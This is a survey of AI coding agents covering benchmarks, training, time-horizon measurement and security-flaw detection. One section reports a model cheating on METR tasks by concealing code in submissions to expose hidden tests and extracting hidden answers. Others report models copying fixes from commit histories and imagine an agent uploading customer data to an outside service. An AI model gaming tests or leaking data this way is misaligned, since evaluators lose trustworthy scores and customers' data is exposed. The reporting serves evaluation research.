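Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time. The table shows systems that used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

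| System | Who chooses the next step | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | The model | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| Moatless | The model | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| AutoCodeRover, second version | The model | 30.7% | Not published |
| Agentless | A fixed script | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| MentatBot, a commercial agent | The model | 38.0% | Not published |

A simple fixed procedure therefore did better than several agents using the same model, at less than a third of SWE-agent's cost. But Agentless also wrote 40 patches per task, while SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run. Choosing the most frequent patch solved 77 tasks. Running the existing tests as well raised this to 81, and adding test scripts written by the model raised it to 96. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 patches was right. A good part of Agentless's success came from making many attempts and filtering them, which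 one can also do with an agent.

The filter was unreliable. Agentless found scripts that reproduced the bug for 213 tasks, but the developers' own fixes passed only 94 of these scripts. When the issue gave no hint of where the fault was, Agentless did worse than the leading commercial agents, probably because those agents could trace the fault from one file to the next.

*Agentic AI Software Engineers* says of Agentless that "there is no autonomy". That is true if autonomy means that the model plans its own work. A programmer fixed the order of Agentless's steps in advance, while the model in SWE-agent chooses its steps as it goes. But if autonomy means how much a system does before a person decides or checks, Agentless has as much as SWE-agent, since both take an issue and return a patch without consulting anyone. Comparing the two therefore gives little evidence about whether people should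 be less involved in the work. It does show that in 2024, letting the model choose its steps did not yet help much on fairly small bug fixes.

More capable models have probably improved the results of agents relative to those of Agentless. By late 2024 an agent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human developers had checked, while Agentless with GPT-4o had solved 38.8%. This is weak evidence because the two systems used different models.

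There is better evidence that newer models need less help from special tools. Shi and colleagues used the same 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to run RepairAgent and a much simpler agent with ordinary shell commands and a main loop of about 100 lines of code. Without the project history that the researchers later added, the simpler agent produced plausible patches for 522 of 854 Java bugs, compared with 348 for RepairAgent. Commercial agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also work in a loop with standard tools. However, none of these results compares a fixed sequence of steps with a loop in which the model chooses each step, using the same recent model for both. Faults in SWE-bench also make later scores harder to interpret.

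### Training models on projects that run

SWE-agent and Agentless used models as their developers had released them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues instead trained a model for the task, SWE-Llama, a version of Meta's CodeLlama. They collected 19,000 human fixes from 37 other projects and trained the model to reproduce each fix from the issue and the relevant files. It solved 0.7% of SWE-bench. In this kind of training, the examples contain finished patches but not how the programmer found the fault, and a correct patch that differs from the human's counts as an error.

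Reinforcement learning needs no model answer. The model makes attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. For a coding agent, the parts are as follows:

- The *task* is a project in a known state, installed so that its code and tests run, together with an issue.
- An *action* is one step of the agent, such as a search, an edit or a test run.
- The *reward* usually comes at the end of the run, for example 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't.

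In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each run gets credit according to how far its reward r is above or below the average of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If two of eight runs pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing run gets a credit of 0.75 and each failing run gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the passing runs and lowers it for the failing ones. A useless search in a passing run gets the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug, so it takes many runs for training to favor the edit over the search. If all eight runs pass or all eight fail, every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard.

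This takes many projects that run, and setting them up is laborious because each needs the right versions of other software. SWE-Gym, from 2024, collected real issues with working environments and tests. SWE-smith, from 2025, instead starts with a project whose tests pass, introduces bugs that make some of them fail, and has a language model write matching issues, so one installed project can yield many tasks. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both first used their tasks for a simpler method than reinforcement learning. They recorded runs by existing models, kept the successful ones and trained a smaller model to imitate them.

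Both methods use tests to judge which runs are good. A wrong patch that passes gets full credit, so training with weak tests can teach a model to overfit to those tests.

### What separates successful runs from failed ones

Researchers call the record of an agent's thoughts, commands and outputs its trajectory. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's successful trajectories had a median of 12 steps, while its unsuccessful ones averaged 21. They suspected that raising the spending limit would help little, since 93% of the successful runs had ended before reaching it.

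The syntax check rejected at least one edit in about half of all runs. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. GPT-4o sorted the failed runs into categories. Better editing tools help with the 23% in which the agent got stuck in a series of bad edits, but do little for the 52% in which its fix didn't solve the problem or was too narrow.

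Benchmark runs leave out the people who normally assign an agent its work and respond to the result. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened between August and November 2025. Unlike the original Copilot, this agent works unattended on an issue that a developer assigns to it. The developer can start another run by mentioning the agent in a comment on the pull request.

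Here too, the pull requests that developers merged had shorter first runs, with a median of 34 steps against 39 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen merged pull request would have a shorter first run than a randomly chosen unmerged one about 58% of the time. The pattern didn't hold for new features. A long run may simply mean that the task was hard, so stopping agents earlier wouldn't necessarily improve their work.

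Developers gave Copilot further instructions at least once on 42% of its pull requests. They merged 78% of these, compared with 62% of the rest. Their comments probably helped, but developers may also have commented mainly on work they considered worth saving. The first comment usually asked for something specific, and Copilot's next run took about half as many steps as its first.

Developers added their own commits to 38% of the merged pull requests where nobody had asked Copilot for further changes. That leaves about 22% of all 7,581 pull requests merged with no further work by Copilot or a person.

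Sohail and colleagues read 20 cases closely. In one, Copilot changed 14 files, and the developer closed the pull request and later solved the issue by changing two. In another, the developer assigned the same issue to Copilot three times. Copilot repeated a naming mistake even after he clarified the issue's title, and he had to correct it again before merging the third attempt. Merging is an imperfect measure of success, since developers can merge code with bugs or close a good pull request they no longer need.

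### Does a project's history still help?

ROSE and SZZ used a project's history, whereas most repair agents use only its current state. HAFixAgent, which Shi and colleagues built on the simple agent described above, uses both. It runs Git's `blame` command, which shows the commit that last changed each line, on the faulty lines. As in SZZ, the assumption is that the last change to those lines may have introduced the bug. If `blame` finds several commits, a language model picks the most relevant one.

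The scaffold then adds one of three things to the agent's instructions: the names of all functions in the files that the commit changed, the faulty function before and after the commit, or the commit's complete changes. The agent then searches, edits and tests as usual. SZZ couldn't trace fixes that only add lines, so HAFixAgent traces the nearest line of code within the five lines above the insertion. This applied to 29% of the Java bugs and 13% of the Python bugs in the study.

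For each language, the table compares the agent without history to the agent with the best of the three kinds of history. A bug counts as fixed if the patch passes all tests.

| Bugs | Number | Fixed without history | Fixed with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java (Defects4J) | 854 | 522 | 545 |
| Python (BugsInPy) | 501 | 272 | 377 |
| Python bugs that need several separate edits in one file | 202 | 54 | 148 |
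| All other Python bugs | 299 | 218 | 229 |

The gain was 4.4% for Java and 38.6% for Python. The Java result is less clear than it looks, because with history the agent fixed 109 bugs it had missed without it, but missed 86 it had fixed before. Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra text can distract the model. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs.

Nearly all of the Python gain comes from bugs that needed several edits in one file. The agent without history fixed only 27% of these, but 56% of the bugs that needed edits in several files, which should be harder. The Python tests also left out the bug descriptions, to avoid giving away the fix, so the history may have replaced information that an agent would normally get from the issue.

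The history added little to the cost. On bugs that every version fixed, the median cost of a repair was between half a cent and 3 cents for Java and between 2 and 7 cents for Python. History made repairs significantly more expensive only for one-line Java bugs, by about a third of a cent.

These tests also skipped the hardest part of handling a real bug report, finding the fault, because the researchers took the faulty lines from the developers' fixes. In a smaller test, they gave the agent locations that were up to five lines off. On 25 Java bugs with several edits in one file, success without history fell from 64% to zero when the location was five lines off, while success with history stayed between 40% and 56%. This suggests that history is most useful when the agent has only a rough idea of where the fault is. The test doesn't show what happens when the agent starts in the wrong file.

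### Many agents on one program

An agent that fixes a bug usually finishes within minutes. For larger jobs, developers can run many agents side by side, each with its own copy of the repository. This works best if the parts of the job are fairly independent. If two agents change the same function, each change may pass its tests on its own, but the combined code may still fail.

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described how agents had ported Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser. Porting a program means rewriting it for a new setting, often in another programming language. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. One engineer supervised the work, which used about 50 workflows, or organised sequences of agent tasks.

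No engineer could have reviewed that in the usual way, because reading every line once would have meant reading a line every 1.8 seconds, day and night, for all 11 days. One person can set the rules, look at samples and investigate failures, but most of the checking has to be done by running the code.

Porting a program suits agents better than most work of its size because the old program already shows what the new one should do. The agents rarely have to guess the intended behaviour, as they had to with the empty list. The same tests of outward behaviour can run on both versions, and any difference in the results is probably a mistake. But Bun's users may rely on behaviour that no test covers.

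## What benchmark scores and time horizons show about coding agents, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench scores are only as trustworthy as the hidden tests behind them. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems meant to exclude faulty ones. To make the selection, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

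An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in late 2024, and by early 2026 the best score had risen to 80.9%. Better models probably account for much of this gain. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined 99 entries on the public leaderboard. They found that no single design consistently did best and that most of the top entries used proprietary models, especially Claude 4 Sonnet.

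Progress then slowed, and the last six points took six months. The remaining problems were either very hard or flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had been confident that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

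That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the change was probably in its training data.

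To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini gave the exact text pattern that a fix had changed when it was given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the real fix and could have revealed it, so another model checked the conversations for hints. The test shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

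### Too strict, too loose or leaked

The crash on the shop's account page can illustrate how tests go wrong. Suppose the issue says only that the page fails for customers without orders, and a benchmark contains one of these tests:

```python
# Too strict: the issue never mentions safe_divide
from shop.stats import average, safe_divide

# Too loose: passes if average returns anything at all
def test_empty_list():
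    average([])
```

The first test fails every patch that doesn't create a function called `safe_divide`, including the shop programmer's two-line patch. OpenAI found a real case of this in the project pylint, where the tests imported a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned. The second test passes a patch that returns "hello" for an empty list, even though an account page shouldn't display that.

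A leaked solution can make even a perfect test useless. The fix may have been in the model's training data, or the benchmark's copy of the repository may still contain later commits. An agent that lists the project's history could then find a commit called "Return 0 for empty lists" and copy it.

A score of 80% may be too low because of strict tests, or too high because of loose tests and leaks. Two agents with the same score may have benefited from different faults.

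### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It had found fewer signs of leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But in July it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

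An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. For each one, AI agents inspected the project and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

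The engineers considered loose tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In about another 25%, a good solution might fail because of strict tests or a vague or misleading description. If no agent could pass these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of them, either by guessing an unstated requirement or by already knowing the answer. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

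Direct evidence shows that models can find leaked solutions to benchmark tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a test by Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in the commit history or on the web for 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

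The model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking.

### Newer tasks from project history

OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro. It called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, because real pull requests often depend on long discussions that the description leaves out. Other researchers still use project histories but check each task more carefully.

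*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with commit messages in which a programmer names the earlier commit that caused a bug. Such a statement is better evidence than SZZ's inference from changed lines. An agent then installs the faulty and fixed versions and runs the programmer's tests on both. It may adapt supporting files but not the program or the tests' expected results. The researchers' software repeats both runs in fresh environments, and a language model checks that the named commit explains the failure.

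In one example, from the monitoring program Checkmk, a programmer had replaced the value `None` with an empty list. Other code treated the empty list as information about a network link and reported the link as down. Four of the five tests passed on both the faulty and fixed versions, so only the fifth, which failed on the faulty version, is evidence of the bug.

Of 522 candidate pairs, 172 passed these checks, and 83 of those were used to evaluate three agents with ten models. The best combination of agent and model repaired 68.7% of the bugs, and the best at writing tests succeeded on 77.1%. A new test had to fail on the faulty program and pass on a repaired one. Naming the exact lines that caused a bug was harder, and different models led on different tasks. Each bug accounts for 1.2 percentage points, so small differences in scores mean little. The code was public from 2023 to 2025, so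 some models may have seen the fixes.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

A project might refuse a patch that passes every hidden test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by five models. The patches were for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It also made acceptance easier by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to require new tests.

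METR also had the reviewers assess 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so reviewers' standards vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were overfitting patches like GenProg's. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and better instructions might prevent many of those faults.

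Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had trouble solving, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real faults.

The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but that evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

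### Measuring tasks by human time

METR estimates time horizons because a benchmark percentage doesn't show how large a job an agent can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals do tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another 4, it counts as a 2-hour task. When there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

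METR fits a curve to these results that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

where t is the task's length in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. Suppose the best fit is a = 4.2 and b = 0.7.

| Task length | a − b log₂ t | Predicted success |
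|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4.2 − 0.7 × 4 = 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 4.2 − 0.7 × 6 = 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 4.2 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

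*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The series so far combines its figures with those in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR changed its tasks during this period, so small differences between models may not be real.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
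| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results file, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023.

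The last figure in the table is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Equal multiples of time may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the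 rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range.

### One model, three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, was even harder to measure because it often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold.

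METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because the curve depends on a few long tasks. If METR counts the attempts at these tasks as successes, the point where predicted success falls to 50% moves far beyond the longest tasks in the set. If METR leaves the attempts out, several of the most informative tasks have no data, and the upper limit of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work.

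METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is the most sensible of the three methods for someone who wants the work done as instructed. But it can underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

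### Real work and open-ended tasks

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which few jobs have. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn little from the results because the tasks are too artificial and the people timed on them are too few and unrepresentative. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work. It also compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project.

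OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's actual research tasks unaided. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

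By this measure, agents had a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours in October, well below METR's 12 hours for a model released in February. OpenAI's hour estimates may assume staff who know its systems, which could explain part of the difference. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures support his view of current ability, but they are weaker evidence about the trend, because they cover only a few months at one company, where success also rose quickly.

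*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since presented an update to METR's tests, on 20 November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

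An earlier METR report, from 5 November, examined the pace of progress at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Those scores combine many benchmarks, so faults in the benchmarks could affect this figure too.

### What the scores leave out about autonomy

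A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR rejects the interpretation that an agent with a two-hour time horizon can safely work alone for two hours.

It also gives little information about the reliability that unsupervised work requires. On the invented curve above, the agent with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Few of its tasks include penalties for mistakes, either. An agent can delete a file, restore it and still succeed, but the same mistake in a shop's live database could lose orders.

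Test scores and merge decisions are both based only on the finished patch. Passing tests shows that the code gives the expected results on particular inputs, and a maintainer's approval shows that someone who knows the project finds the change good enough to keep. If an agent traced the shop's crash by uploading the customer database to an outside debugging service and then wrote the correct two lines, the patch would pass the tests, and a maintainer who saw only those lines would probably merge it. A more careful agent that stopped to ask what a new customer should see would fail the same benchmark task, because nobody is there to answer.

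## Finding and fixing security flaws, from classifiers to agents, 2018 to 2026

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a fault that lets someone make a program do something its owner has forbidden, such as show another customer's orders. Ordinary tests seldom catch these flaws because they mostly check that the program handles normal inputs correctly. Companies therefore employ specialists to look for them, and many pay rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report them. In 2018, machine-learning systems only marked code as suspicious. By 2025, some could find a flaw, prove it was real and write a patch without human help.

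### Code as a sequence

Older detection tools used rules that experts had written by hand. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *VulDeePecker*, trained a neural network to learn the signs of a flaw from examples in C and C++. Suppose the shop's program contains this C function:

```c
void save_name(char *name) {
    char label[20];
    count_visit();
    strcpy(label, name);
}
```

The array `label` has room for 20 characters, but `strcpy` copies the whole name however long it is. A long name therefore overwrites whatever the computer has stored next to the array. VulDeePecker would process the function as follows:

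1. It looks for calls to library functions, which many flaws involve. Here it finds `strcpy`.
2. It follows the data from there and keeps only the lines connected to the call's inputs, including lines in other functions. `count_visit()` drops out. Li and colleagues call the remaining lines a code gadget.
3. It replaces the programmer's names with placeholders such as `VAR1` and `FUN1`, much as Tufano and colleagues did for bug fixes.
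4. It turns each token into a list of numbers. A network that reads the sequence both forwards and backwards then classifies the gadget as vulnerable or safe.

The training labels came from two public collections. More than nine in ten of the programs came from a collection made up largely of artificial examples, each already marked as good or bad. For real programs, a gadget counted as vulnerable if it contained a line that a security patch had changed or deleted, and the researchers checked these labels by hand.

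VulDeePecker reached a precision of 86.9%, so about seven in eight of its alarms were right, and it found 83.9% of the vulnerable gadgets. On one type of flaw, it did far better than three rule-based tools. For that type, however, it raised false alarms on 22.9% of the safe gadgets from real software, compared with 3.4% of those from the mostly artificial collection. Li and colleagues attributed the higher rate to the small number of real examples in the training data.

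### Code as a graph

When code is treated as a sequence, two lines that affect each other can be far apart. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) therefore represented each function as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code. Four kinds of link show how the pieces nest, in what order they can run, where the same variable appears again, and which tokens are next to each other in the text.

Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes its code. The network updates every node's numbers in six rounds, using those of its neighbours. The numbers for the `strcpy` node can then reflect the size of the array, which is set on another line. A final stage picks out the most relevant nodes and calculates the probability that the function is vulnerable.

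Four security researchers spent 600 hours deciding which commits in four large C projects had fixed a vulnerability. Every function that such a commit had changed then counted as vulnerable in its earlier version. Devign scored 73.3% on these projects by the F1 measure, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

About 47% of the functions in this dataset were vulnerable, far more than in any real program. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the share to 10%, which they considered realistic, the score fell to 27.3%. The static analysers they tried scored lower.

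Much of that drop comes from how F1 is calculated. A program that flags every function has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of vulnerable functions, which gives an F1 of 64% on the first dataset and 18% on the second. Devign beat this by about nine points on both datasets, so it had learned something, but much less than its F1 of 73% on the first dataset suggests.

### The same classifiers on realistic code

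*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four published classifiers on a new set of vulnerable and safe functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system. The precision of one of them, VulDeePecker, fell from 86.9% to 11.1%, and retraining it on the new data raised this only to 17.7%.

Four years later, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They built PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions with more reliable labels, and compared it with an older benchmark, BigVul. The table gives F1 scores.

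| Classifier | Earlier score | Same classifier on realistic code | After retraining on realistic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| Devign | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |

The first two rows are from Chakraborty and colleagues, who rebuilt Devign from its description because its code wasn't public. The other two are from Ding and colleagues. Before retraining, StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored lower on PrimeVul than the 5.2% that a program flagging everything would score.

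### Duplicates, wrong labels and missing context

Duplication was one cause of the inflated scores. If the shop also had a function `save_city` written in the same way, replacing the names would make the two gadgets identical. If one was in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier could label the test gadget correctly just by memorizing the training one. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 67% of VulDeePecker's samples were duplicates after this kind of processing. Ding and colleagues also found exact copies in datasets that kept the original code, including 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in one dataset.

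Splitting the data at random can also let a classifier train on a fix from 2020 and then be tested on the flaw that the fix repaired. PrimeVul avoids this by training on the oldest commits and testing on the newest.

The labels were often wrong as well. In most datasets, every function that a security fix had changed was labelled vulnerable, even if the change only tidied the code. Ding and colleagues had three people check 50 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of several datasets. In the one based on Devign's data, only 24% were vulnerable, despite the 600 hours of work. An earlier check of BigVul had found 25%.

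Even a correct label may be impossible to predict from the function alone. The shop's `save_name` function is safe if every caller first cuts the name to ten characters, but the same code is vulnerable if even one caller doesn't. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that almost none could be judged vulnerable or safe without knowing how other code calls them. Yet nine in ten papers on the problem in the previous five years had classifiers judge each function on its own. A classifier that scores well on such a dataset has probably learned to recognize something other than the flaw, such as a project's naming conventions.

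PrimeVul's hardest test fits this explanation. It pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version, which often differs by a line or less. After retraining, StarCoder2 labelled both correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, did no better than guessing. These models are old, so the results don't show what current ones can do. Researchers still use the pairs, and *Reva* (2026) uses them to compare a fast detector with agents that run on the same recent models.

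### Why an accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose a much better classifier recognises 95% of vulnerable functions and also 95% of safe ones. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1 - p)}$$

| Code | Share of functions that are vulnerable | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
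| Devign's dataset | 47% | 94% |
| PrimeVul's test set | 2.7% | 34% |
| A program with one flaw per 1,000 functions | 0.1% | 2% |

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions. The classifier would flag 660 of the vulnerable functions and 1,261 of the safe ones. In the last row, a programmer would have to check about fifty alarms to find one flaw, and would probably give up long before finding it.

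Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides the problem. A program that calls every function safe has an accuracy of 97.3% on PrimeVul, slightly higher than the retrained StarCoder2's 97.0%. Ding and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the share of flaws a classifier misses when false alarms are limited to 0.5% of safe functions. By this measure StarCoder2 missed 90% of the flaws, finding 72 with up to 126 false alarms.

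### Proving a flaw by running the program

A system that can run the program can prove a flaw exists by finding an input that triggers it, instead of relying on a probability. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, have worked this way for decades. Anyone can repeat the proof by running the program on the same input. Because the input has to pass through the surrounding code to reach the function, it also shows that none of that code makes the function safe.

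Language models added the ability to read code and decide where to look for flaws, construct inputs that a program won't reject immediately, and write patches. An input that proves a flaw exists also helps with the repair, because it serves as the kind of failing test that GenProg needed. As with GenProg, the patch may pass every test and still be wrong.

Some security flaws never cause a crash. A page that shows one customer's orders to another runs normally, so a system can recognise the fault only if it knows who should have access. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in August 2026 that its agent system NOVA had found several such flaws in open-source projects.

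### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of such systems so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but on simplified programs for an artificial computer. The later contest used real open-source projects of the kind that hospitals and energy systems depend on, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one team's system. The organisers planted flaws in C and Java code, so they knew how many there were to find.

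Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and to set themselves up. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that came second, reports that the rules prohibited human interaction. A team scored points when its system found a flaw, proved it and patched it correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

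In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). In the final, they found 54 and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from the US health research agency ARPA-H.

DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the flaws and patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". Both figures fit a total of 63 flaws, so the 68% is a share of all the flaws, and the systems patched 80% of those they found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws instead, which lowers the rates to 77% found and 61% patched. By either count, the systems improved a great deal in a year.

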